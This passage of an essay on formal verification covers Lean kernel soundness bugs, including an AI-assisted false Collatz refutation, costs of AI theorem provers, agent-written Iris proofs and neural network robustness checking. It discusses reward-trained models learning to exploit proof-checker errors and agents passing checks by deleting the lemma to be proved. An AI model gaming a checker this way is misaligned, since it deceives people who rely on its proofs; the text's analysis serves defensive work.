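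The clean fuzzing result for the proved code is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems. Lean's type system and array checks prevent most memory errors in any Lean program, with or without theorems, and Claude attributed the result to the type system. The fuzzers also tested for crashes and memory errors, so they could easily have missed a wrong output.

### Honest and hostile authors

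A kernel error matters much more if whoever writes the proof is looking for it. Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts one in a billion invalid proofs. If someone submits a thousand proofs with accidental flaws, there is about a one-in-a-million chance that the kernel accepts any of them. But someone who knows about the error can submit a proof that exploits it and succeed every time.

An AI system can learn to exploit errors in a proof checker without anyone intending it. If training rewards a model for every proof that Lean accepts, a file that exploits a kernel error earns the same reward as a real proof. The LessWrong post *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* predicts that models will learn to do this, because models trained by reward have so often learned to cheat.

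A hostile author can also attack Lean through programs in a Lean file that run while Lean reads it. Mathematicians use such programs to define their own notation, but an attacker could use them to change what the word "theorem" does or to tamper with the Lean installation. For untrusted proofs, Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called *comparator*. It processes the file in a sandbox, exports the finished proof as plain data and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. The exported data cannot run code, but an attacker can still use it to exploit an error in the kernel that checks it.

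In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for such errors with guidance from experts and found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq's kernel and none in Lean's official kernel. One was found in Lean's kernel about four months later.

### The false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a kernel error that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A hostile program could use the error to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if the program ran in the same process. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, explains that such a program already had simpler ways to cheat and that the error did not affect comparator.

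The next error was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "proof", produced with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the "proof", and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

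Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explained the failure in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The error concerned *inductive types*, types defined by rules for building their values. A list, for example, is either empty or an element followed by another list. For some of the more complicated definitions, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. This step dropped parts of the original definition, so the kernel never checked them. Lean's normal front end checks these parts, so an attacker had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls this a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

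Nanoda did check those parts, but it failed to check a name elsewhere. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it. Kumar's file contained a faulty expression that the old nanoda accepted, hidden where Lean's kernel did not check. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the refutation to a short proof of False and reported it. An hour later, the developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the missing parts, and they released it the same day. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that the error had also worked against comparator and advises anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

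More errors followed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists three further soundness errors, one of which affected users of comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes another three, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored the results of its comparisons in a way that made later answers depend on the order of earlier ones.
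- A test of whether an expression was a logical statement answered "no" for some malformed expressions, when it should have rejected them.
- A counter in the run-time library could overflow and corrupt the kernel's memory, on machines with at least 18 GB of it free.

Lean's developers fixed eight soundness errors in the month to 21 August, including the two July errors. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) also reports that older versions of GMP, an external library for arithmetic with large numbers, had bugs that could make Lean's results wrong. The developers now require a newer version. They have also made the kernel check the rules it generates for inductive types, which it used to install without checking.

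### What a second checker adds

The usual defence against kernel errors is to check each proof with several programs written by different people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. If two checkers each wrongly accept one in a thousand invalid proofs, and their errors are independent, both will accept only one in a million. A third such checker reduces this to one in a billion.

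This calculation assumes that invalid proofs arrive at random, but an adversary chooses them. The adversary succeeds only if every checker has an error that the adversary can find. If the chance of that is one in two for each checker, the chance that all of them have such an error is one in four with two checkers and one in eight with three. The adversary must also exploit all the errors with the same file, which may be impossible. The Collatz file shows that this can be done even when the errors are unrelated.

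The errors are not always independent either. The release notes and the postmortem describe how other checkers fared against the Collatz file and the three errors from OpenAI. One of these checkers is lean4lean, which is written in Lean:

| Error in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive types (Collatz) | older version fooled by an unrelated bug | has the same error |
| Stored comparisons | rejected both false proofs | not reported |
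| Test for logical statements | accepted the false proof | believed to be unaffected |
| Counter overflow | unaffected | not reported |

Lean4lean had the Collatz error because it copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. A current version of nanoda would have stopped the attack in three of the four cases. That is useful, but one miss in four is far more than one in a million. A second checker also can't establish whether the theorem is the right one, and it may be unable to repeat calculations that ran outside the kernel, like the 25 programs in the finite-field proof.

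The alternative is to prove the checker correct. *Verification of Milawa down to Machine Code* (Myreen, 2019) describes such a proof for Milawa, a prover whose kernel is about 2,000 lines of Lisp and runs on a Lisp system of about 7,000 processor instructions. The proof connects the rules of Milawa's logic to a formal description of the processor, so it also covers the translation to machine code and the run-time library. In Lean, a proof that covered only the kernel's source code could have exposed the missing check for inductive types, but not the counter overflow.

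Kumar is a co-author of Candle, another verified checker, and published his refutation partly to promote a company that uses it. However, neither Candle nor Milawa checks proofs in Lean's logic. Mario Carneiro and others are trying to prove lean4lean correct, but inductive types, the source of the Collatz error, are among the last parts left to formalize. Their work is harder because Lean's logic has no complete mathematical description apart from what the kernel accepts. A less laborious approach, Joachim Breitner's lean-inductive-models, translates inductive types into simpler definitions that are easier to check. It caught both false proofs based on stored comparisons.

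### Do the errors discredit the method?

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) argues that a method that rests everything on one small, heavily audited program is deeply flawed, and it attributes the failure of the independent checkers to "shared architectural blind spots". For the Collatz file, this contradicts the postmortem, which found two unrelated bugs in Lean's kernel and nanoda. The phrase better describes lean4lean's copied error and perhaps the August proof that nanoda also accepted. Readers don't have to trust the language model that wrote a proof, although the article says they do, because the kernel checks the result. They do have to trust compilers and operating systems, but so does anyone who relies on tests instead.

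Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, takes a calmer view. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he declines to gloat over Lean's soundness bugs, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had them too. The Lean errors were also small, and the developers fixed them quickly. The three from OpenAI all required a deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt proofs by honest authors.

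The LessWrong post on soundness bugs describes a $256 bet between two people who both expect more such errors but disagree about whether experts will notice them in time. Max, who works on cybersecurity and formal methods, bets that within a year somebody will publish a false AI-generated proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean programmers. Thomas, who writes Lean tools, bets against it because exploits break easily. For example, Lean rejects the malformed definition from the Collatz file before it reaches the kernel if the definition is written as ordinary source code. He worries more about a small exploit inside a very large proof, and Anthropic's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, announced in November 2026, has about 17 million lines.

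Thomas has the better case for famous theorems, because a surprising result attracts experts within hours. The case is weaker for proof-carrying code. If an AI agent supplies a routine proof that a payment program obeys its safety policy, probably nobody will look at it, and these errors matter precisely when the supplier is untrusted. The consumer can keep the proof and check it again whenever the developers repair the kernel, which would expose a fraud like Kumar's, but the program may already have made its payments by then.

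## The cost of producing and checking proofs

A consumer who keeps a proof can recheck it after every repair to the proof checker's kernel, using only some computer time. Most of the cost of a proved program comes from other work. Somebody has to write the specification, and a person or an AI system has to find the proof, which the recipient then checks. Somebody also has to repair the proof whenever the code, the specification or the proof tools change.

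For the withdrawal program, all four tasks take very little work. The specification is two short conditions, the proof is one substitution, and a checker confirms it almost instantly. If the bank then lets customers overdraw by 100, the postcondition becomes balance ≥ −100, the old proof no longer proves the right formula, and somebody has to work out that the new precondition is balance + 100 ≥ amount. In larger programs, AI systems have mainly reduced the work of finding proofs and, to some extent, of repairing them.

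### Searching without knowing when to stop

A search through all possible texts eventually finds a proof if one exists, but no general procedure can calculate how long to keep looking. Suppose a procedure could take any statement and calculate a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. We could then find out whether a program M stops on an input w by generating every text up to the maximum length for the statement "M stops on w" and checking whether any of them proves it. If M does stop, such a proof exists, because it can list M's steps. So if none of the texts is a proof, M runs forever. This would solve Turing's halting problem, which no procedure can do.

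In practice, a proof search stops when its budget runs out, which reveals little about whether the statement is true. Keles points out in a blog post comparing proofs with tests that the statement may be false, or the prover may not have found the proof yet. A prover could search indefinitely for a proof that the summing loop returns 2ⁿ − 1, whereas running the loop with n = 3 immediately refutes the claim. EasyProver therefore tries to prove both a statement and its negation. In a test by Ganguly and colleagues, it proved 588 and refuted 9 of 600 verification conditions from NTP4VC, a benchmark derived from programs in C and in the verification language Why3.

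SMT solvers search for proofs automatically but can be unpredictable. To use a fact such as "every element before position lo is smaller than the key", a solver has to pick particular positions to try, using rules of thumb that can depend on details as trivial as the order of the formulas. If a programmer adds an unrelated line, the solver may try other positions first and run out of time, even though the program is still correct. A talk on the Lean website describes this problem with Z3, the solver that Leo de Moura created before Lean. Z3 helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but minor edits to the code broke the proofs it had found about whole programs. De Moura started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proving with proofs that people guide.

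### Half a day per line

The usual baseline for proof effort before AI systems wrote proofs is the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and passes messages between them. Its developers proved in Isabelle that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. According to Kleppmann, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C in 2009, and the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C.

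At that rate, the seven-line binary search would take three or four days to prove correct, which a company might accept for code that runs everywhere. A million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years, even if the work grew only in proportion to the program's length. If 300 people in the world could write such proofs, that program would occupy all of them for more than seven years.

### What AI provers cost

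In *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, Xu, Ong and colleagues (2026) collect the language-model costs of several AI provers. Most of these provers worked on mathematics, including PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) report costs for CoCo-Prover, their own system for proofs about programs.

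| Prover | Benchmark | Solved | Dollars per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph | PutnamBench | 99.4% | 68 |
| AxProverBase | PutnamBench | 54% | 12.60 (average over several benchmarks) |
| Numina | Putnam competition of 2025 | 12 of 12 | about 50, up to 1,000 for the hardest |
| Archon | research-level mathematics | – | 975 |
| CoCo-Prover | NTP4VC, first 300 conditions | 89.3% | 0.90 |
| CoCo-Prover | VERINA, 189 small programs | 100% | 1.30 |

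Numina's score comes from Ganguly and colleagues. The prices for CoCo-Prover are for GPT-5.6 Terra. Each price is the total spent on solved problems divided by the number solved, so it excludes spending on unsolved problems.

Problems about programs are cheaper here partly because many of them are routine. In one task that Yao and colleagues describe, ordinary automation proved one goal without a language model, while two others needed very different amounts of reasoning. Cost also depends on the choice of model. CoCo-Prover solved 284 of 300 conditions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, at $2.18 per solved condition, and 285 of the same 300 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.41 per solved condition.

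Success rates have risen quickly. The original evaluation of VERINA in 2025 reported a best proof rate of 4.9%, and CoCo-Prover and EasyProver have each since settled all 189 of its problems. CoCo-Prover also scored 100% on CLEVER, but some of CLEVER's original reference specifications are impossible to meet, so the score is probably for a corrected version.

Part of the cost comes from agents resending the whole conversation to the language model each time they use a tool, for example to look up an error. If every step adds one page, an agent sends 55 pages in total over 10 steps and 210 over 20. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which reduces the added cost. To cut down on lookups, Xu and colleagues let their agent edit the proof as a tree in which every step already shows what remains to be proved. On problems that both agents solved, an agent from Amazon cost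 2.3 to 4.7 times as much as theirs.

### A coding agent proves a whole library

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) tested whether an ordinary coding agent with no built-in proof strategy could write difficult proofs. The system, Aria, used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. Its main target was Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs whose threads share memory. Proving a single Iris lemma can take an expert hours or days.

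For each lemma, the researchers deleted the human proof and kept the statement, the definitions and the rest of the file. The agent could not use the internet or see the file's history, where it could have found the deleted proof. It wrote a proof, and a surrounding program called the harness checked it with Rocq's kernel. If the kernel rejected the proof, the harness returned the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal. The agent could try again up to 30 times.

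The harness also stopped any proof command after 300 seconds, blocked new axioms, and checked that the agent had not removed or weakened the lemma. Kan and colleagues stress this last check because a file still passes the kernel if the agent deletes the lemma it was supposed to prove.

Aria proved every lemma in all four sets:

| Set | Lemmas | Proved on first attempt | Most retries for one lemma |
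|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, four core modules | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| RustBelt, safety proofs for Rust's standard library | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Three files of Iris not yet ported to Lean | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Earlier AI provers had completed barely one in eight of the reglang proofs. The Iris run took about 380 hours of model time, with no human intervention after it started. The average lemma took 321 seconds and the hardest took 4.7 hours. Kan and colleagues ran Aria on a subscription rather than paying per use, so their results don't include a price per lemma.

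Since the Iris proofs are public, the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues reply that the new proofs differ from the originals, except for trivial one-line lemmas. They add that nobody had yet written Lean proofs for the 72 lemmas in the last set. This only partly addresses the concern, because the Rocq versions of those files are also public and a model could have adapted their proofs.

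The library itself helped more. Iris's developers had already chosen which 4,257 lemmas to prove and in what order, and had stated each one precisely. All of the lemmas were true, and an agent stuck on one could adapt the proof of a similar lemma nearby. Agents often did this, according to the logs.

The result also depended on the model and the retries. *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly small open models on 100 theorems from real Rocq projects, giving each model one attempt per theorem and no feedback. The 600 attempts yielded 21 valid proofs, and three of the models produced none. Kan and colleagues also tried the open model Kimi K2.6 inside Aria. It proved all 40 lemmas in a file with short proofs, taking about seven times as long as Claude, but often failed on lemmas whose proofs were longer than about fifty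 lines.

### Finding the lemmas

AEGIS, the set of translated Rust programs on which EasyProver proved only 52.7% of the statements, supplies no lemmas. An AI agent wrote the statements, each about a complete program, and the prover had to find the invariants and intermediate steps itself. For the binary search, it would have to work out the invariant from the contract and the code.

EasyProver proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of the explicit contracts. It proved 66.7% of the statements about easy puzzles and 37.6% of those about hard ones. It had solved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems, so a lack of mathematical ability probably doesn't explain its failures. The 2,000 sampled statements were all meant to be true, and Ganguly and colleagues had removed those that random testing refuted, but some of the 943 that EasyProver could not settle may still be false.

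A time limit longer than half an hour would presumably have raised the score, though Aria needed only about five minutes for an average Iris lemma. The two are hard to compare directly because they used different models on different material. Still, I think the missing lemmas explain much of the gap.

The results for CoCo-Prover support the same conclusion. CoCo-Prover first tries proof automation that needs no language model. For the remaining goals, a language model chooses whether to attempt a direct proof, propose a lemma that several goals can share, or review a failed attempt to find the error. When Yao and colleagues disabled lemma proposals, the cost on 30 test problems rose by 41.6% and the number solved fell from 30 to 27.

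Lemmas matter even more in larger programs. Vero has 43 tasks, each drawn from a whole code repository whose parts share definitions and lemmas. Ordinary coding agents solved at most 3 tasks, while CoCo-Prover solved 26 with the best of the three models, leaving 17 unsolved.

### Pricing seL4 again

Xu and colleagues estimate what an AI prover would charge for seL4. They count about 70,000 proof goals in its verification and about 140,000 in the project's full history, because developers often revise statements when they find mistakes or the code changes. At AxProverBase's average of $12.60 per problem, this gives:

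```
 70,000 × $12.60 =   $882,000
140,000 × $12.60 = $1,764,000
```

For comparison, if a person-year costs $200,000, the original 20 person-years would cost $4 million. Xu and colleagues add that an industrial system could cost far more than seL4.

The estimate assumes that seL4's goals are about as hard as the problems behind the $12.60 average. Yao and colleagues ran the same prover on three sets of small verification problems, where GPT-5.6 Terra cost between $0.49 and $1.81 per solved problem. At CoCo-Prover's price of $0.90 per verification condition, seL4 would cost only $63,000 to $126,000. But goals inside a large project can depend on thousands of the project's own definitions, and the results for Vero suggest that this makes them harder to prove.

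Failed attempts also cost money. At a 54% success rate, spending $12.60 per problem comes to about $23 per proof. CoCo-Prover failed on 32 of the 300 conditions in NTP4VC. If each failure reached the $30 per-problem limit, the average cost per solved condition rises from $0.90 to about $4.50.

The bigger difficulty is that the theorem about the kernel depends on every goal, including those the prover fails to prove. At CoCo-Prover's failure rate, about 7,500 of the 70,000 goals would remain unproved. If an expert needed one working day for each, proving them would take 34 person-years, more than the entire original proof took.

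Finally, the estimate starts from a list of goals that somebody has already written. seL4's developers began without one and had to discover the kernel's invariants and split the proof into manageable pieces, work that AEGIS and Vero suggest is hardest for AI systems. An estimate of $0.9 million is probably too high for proving seL4's existing lemmas again, but even $1.8 million could be much too low for verifying a new kernel of the same size, starting from the code and a top-level specification.

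Time is less of an obstacle. At Aria's average speed on Iris, one agent would need 260 days for 70,000 goals, and a hundred agents would need less than three days.

A smaller project shows how much time AI systems can save when an expert directs the work. Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker, like the one in Rust's compiler, enforces rules about which parts of a program may change a piece of memory. According to a talk on the Lean website, the work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without Claude. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies.

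### Checking 17 million lines

Checking is the only work that a code consumer can't leave to the supplier. For Necula and Lee's packet filters, it took one or two milliseconds. The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

The proof consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The proof is also longer than Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Trail of Bits puts at 13 million lines.

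Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports a proof of the Riemann hypothesis completed with Claude. Nobody could read the whole proof, but the Lean community certified it the next day. The article also gives checking times from tests by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT. The checker Nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, about 10,000 lines a second. Another checker, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

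These programs check an exported copy of the proof, so the times don't include compiling the source files. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte export exactly. Downloading that much data at 100 megabits a second would take 82 minutes, longer than either check. Two further checks with Lean's official kernel were still running when ENTER.CO published the article, although the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

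Much of the work went into confirming that the checkers had checked the right thing. The community confirmed that the theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. If those proofs cover everything that matters, they protect against errors like the one behind the false Collatz refutation better than adding more unverified checkers would.

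Understanding the proof of the Riemann hypothesis will take far longer than checking it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A code consumer doesn't need to understand why a program obeys the safety policy, so the few minutes of checking would be enough.

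Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the proof. For comparison, ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel to partly solve another of the Clay Institute's problems.

### Formulas that grow too fast

Checking a finished proof may be quick, but computing the verification conditions inside a proof assistant can be surprisingly slow. The talk on the Lean website illustrates this with a challenge from Andres Erbsen, who works on verification at Google:

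```
input b
a := b
a := a + a;  a := a − b        (repeat this line n times)
```

The value of a starts equal to b, and each round doubles a and then subtracts b, so a equals b after every round. A tool that never simplified would write a's value after one round as (b + b) − b, in which b appears three times. It would appear seven times after two rounds and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 times after n rounds, which is more than two million for 20 rounds.

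Simplifying after each instruction, or storing repeated parts only once, avoids this explosion. The tool can still be slow if every step goes through the whole remaining program, because with 1,000 instructions it would process about 500,000 in total instead of 1,000. With Lean's standard machinery, the time for Erbsen's challenge grew faster than the program did, and Chlipala's group had documented the same problem in Rocq.

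Lean's developers responded with SymM, a framework that preserves shared parts and reuses earlier work. On a version of the challenge, its running time grew only in proportion to the program's size, up to n = 1,000. In preliminary tests, a Lean-based verifier called Velvet went from being about three times slower than Dafny to being faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

Chlipala would like to redesign the hardware that runs proof tools. He reports that the speed of automated proof tools ends up limiting most of the student research projects he supervises at MIT. Engineers have built chips, compilers and libraries specifically for machine learning, and he argues that formal verification deserves the same effort. He calls the idea speculative and gives few details.

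Faster hardware helps little when a tool's work grows exponentially. If a tool writes out a's value in full, the work doubles each round, so a processor 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more rounds in the same time (2¹⁰ is 1,024). The software has to improve first. Special hardware could then help with searches that try thousands of small proof steps, but it would do less for a system like Aria, since the 380 hours for Iris count only the time the language model spent reasoning and writing proofs.

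### Repairing proofs

A proof about one version of a program may not hold for the next, so it has to be checked again and repaired as the program changes. Suppose a proof costs $1,000 to find, and each weekly change to the program breaks a tenth of it. If repairing the broken part costs as much as proving it did originally, repairs come to $5,200 in the first year, over five times the cost of finding the proof.

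When a theorem changes, a proof assistant at least shows which parts of the proof have broken. In a talk, de Moura quotes a mathematician whose team had proved a theorem in Lean with the constant 12 when a new paper improved the constant to 11. The team changed the number in the main theorem and ran Lean again. About 90% of the proof's thousands of lines still worked, and Lean marked the rest in red.

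How much of a proof breaks when a definition changes depends on how the proof is written. Aria's first version of one Iris proof handled a definition's cases one by one, with a long run of identical one-word commands. If a developer added a case in the middle, the later commands would no longer match their cases. A second agent rewrote the proof so that one command handled all the routine cases, and Rocq rechecked it. Kernels accept both versions, so a supplier paid only for accepted proofs has little reason to deliver the one less likely to break.

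Changes to the tools also make repairs necessary. CLEVER dates from 2025, but Ganguly and colleagues could carry over only 143 of its 161 problems to the version of Lean they used in 2026.

AI systems appear to be good at repairing proofs. An agent repaired the SPARK proof in an hour. Microsoft engineers keep optimizing SymCrypt for new processors, and Son Ho, who works on its verification, says the team now verifies code faster than it can write it. Neither example shows how much effort repair takes over the life of a program, and nobody seems to have published such a figure for a large project whose proofs AI systems maintain.

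### Proofs or tests

Kleppmann argues that, for most systems, bugs have cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Suppose a component of 1,000 lines has a one-in-ten chance each year of a bug that costs $100,000, so the expected loss is $10,000 a year. At seL4's rate, a proof would take 500 working days, which is too much work to justify preventing that loss. If an AI system can find the proof for $2,000, the proof pays for itself within a year, provided that the specification and the repairs cost less than $8,000.

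He also expects demand to grow, since a proof could replace human review of code that AI systems write. But he concedes that users, rather than developers, often bear the cost of bugs. Developers who don't bear that cost may not buy even a cheap proof unless customers demand one.

Keles likes formal verification but doubts the larger claims made for it. Like Galois, he notes that most programs have no formal specification, and he adds that a proof needs a mathematical model of whatever it is about. We have good models for pointers and threads, but not for how fast a program runs on a particular processor and memory. A tester can run the program on that machine and time it.

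Keles also objects that code written for proof assistants can be slow. Proof assistants traditionally define a whole number as either zero or the successor of another number, so adding a million to a million takes about a million steps. Programmers can substitute ordinary machine numbers, but unless they prove that the substitution is correct, it becomes part of the trusted base. Keles prefers to verify a simple version of a program, write a separate fast version, and compare the two on the same random inputs. These tests give good evidence that the fast version is correct, but they don't prove it.

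The work of writing a specification is a weaker objection to proofs than it seems, because random testing also needs someone to specify which outputs are wrong. If a specification for a sorting routine requires only that the output be sorted, a routine that always returns an empty list will pass both a test and a proof. Once a specification exists, a proof still takes work to find and repair, while testing carries the risk of damage from the bugs it misses.

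Searching for a proof that a small, stable function is correct now costs about a dollar, and a proof is often a better choice than tests. For a program whose requirements change every week, the work of repairing proofs could easily outweigh their benefit, and tests can start with whichever requirements are already clear. The same is true of a large program whose invariants nobody has found.

The case for proofs over tests is stronger when code is untrusted, because a hostile supplier can hide bad behaviour where tests are unlikely to find it. If a program misbehaves only for one particular 64-bit input, a billion random tests have about a one-in-18-billion chance of hitting it. A proof covers every input. The consumer can also write one safety policy and apply it to every program, so the work of writing it is spread over more programs as the number of suppliers grows. The suppliers still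 have to find and repair the proofs, but AI systems have now made that affordable for small programs.

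## What can be proved about a trained neural network

AI provers can often work out why a program is correct by reading it, because somebody had a reason for each line, but a neural network's behaviour comes from numbers called weights, which nobody chose. Each layer uses its weights to compute weighted sums of the previous layer's values, then applies a simple function to each sum. The most common function, *ReLU*, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network makes few errors on a set of examples.

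The program that runs a network is short, and proving that it multiplies and adds correctly would be fairly easy. But the same proof would cover a network that recognizes traffic signs and one with random weights, since they differ only in their weights. The weights aren't divided into modules with contracts, so a prover can't verify one part and then rely on its postcondition. Most tasks also lack a specification. Engineers train a network to recognize cats because they can't write down which arrangements of pixels show a cat.

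### Local robustness

Researchers usually get around the missing specification by comparing a network with itself. A network f is *locally robust* at an input x, for a distance ε, if no input within that distance changes its answer:

```
for every x′:   if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,   then f(x′) = f(x)
```

For a colour image, each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in red, green or blue. A typical ε is 2/255, which is two of the 255 steps between dark and bright. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such numbers, and each can take five values within that distance, so a proof must cover about 10²¹⁴⁷ images.

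Local robustness can be specified without defining a cat, but it doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is right. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere, just as a sorting function that only runs `return []` always returns a sorted list. The property also covers only inputs close to the chosen images, not new photographs.

### Interval bounds

The simplest way to prove local robustness is to calculate the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden layer:

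```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − h2              the answer is "yes" if y > 0
```

For the input (2, 1), h1 is 3, h2 is 1 and y is 2, so the answer is "yes". The table follows the bounds through the network for two values of ε:

| | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.75 to 2.25 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| x2 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| h1 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.8 to 4.2 |
| h2 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.2 |
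| y, from the bounds | 1 to 3 | −0.4 to 4.2 |
| y, true range | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.8 to 3.2 |

For ε = 0.25, the lower bound on y is above zero, which proves that the answer is always "yes". For ε = 0.6, the answer is still always "yes", but the bounds don't prove it. The lower bound of −0.4 combines the lowest h1, which occurs at x1 = 1.4, with the highest h2, which occurs at x1 = 2.6. No single input produces both, but the interval method bounds h1 and h2 separately, ignoring that they depend on the same x1.

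The error grows with depth. Suppose a deeper network repeats the same step, replacing each pair of values by their sum and their difference. Two such layers turn (x1, x2) into (2·x1, 2·x2), so the true range of the second value doubles. The interval doubles in width at each layer and therefore quadruples. Starting from (2, 1) with ε = 0.1, the second value has these ranges:

| Layers | True range | Interval bounds |
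|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| 6 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 1.6 to 14.4 |
| 8 | 14.4 to 17.6 | −9.6 to 41.6 |

After eight layers, the bounds no longer even show that the value is positive.

### Exact answers and better bounds

An exact method considers the two states of each ReLU separately. In the small network with ε = 0.6, h1 is always positive, so only h2 has to be split into cases. If x1 − x2 is positive, y equals 2·x2, which is at least 0.8. Otherwise h2 is zero and y equals x1 + x2, which is at least 1.8. The output is "yes" in both cases, so the network is robust.

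A network with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, describes an SMT solver that tries to avoid checking most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent and repairs them later. It considers the ReLU's two states separately only when repairs aren't enough. Katz and colleagues tested the solver on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 prototype networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination could involve about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

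They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the condition "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − max(0, c − a − b), which is 0 only if a and b are false and c is true. A network can add up many such terms, and the total equals the number of conditions only if all of them hold. Further ReLUs can rule out inputs between 0 and 1, since a − max(0, 2a − 1) is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network ever reaches that total could quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, and no known method can do that.

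This result also weakens the usual advantage of proofs, which is that they are easier to check than to find. A single run of the network confirms a counterexample to robustness, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases. Even the shortest proof could be too long for a supplier to send with the network.

Practical tools combine better bounds with selective splitting. *Linear bound propagation* keeps formulas in terms of the inputs, not just numbers. For ε = 0.6, x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 2.2, and on that range h2 never rises above the straight line from 0 at the left end to 2.2 at the right end. Replacing h2 with this line gives

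```
y ≥ 0.083·x1 + 1.917·x2 − 0.183
```

which is at least 0.7 for all permitted inputs. That is close to the true minimum of 0.8 and enough for a proof.

If the bounds are still too loose, *branch and bound* splits the problem and computes new bounds for each part. Here, even plain intervals are enough after one split. For x1 between 1.4 and 2, y is at least 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, and for x1 between 2 and 2.6, it is at least 2.4 − 2.2 = 0.2. Tools can also split on the state of a ReLU, as an exact method does. Each split can double the remaining work, so good bounds save time by reducing the number of splits.

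### What the verification competitions show

Since 2020, developers of these tools have compared them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, usually of minutes or less. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, the networks ranged from about 100 parameters (mostly weights) to 138 million. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list a wide range of tasks, including these:

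| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
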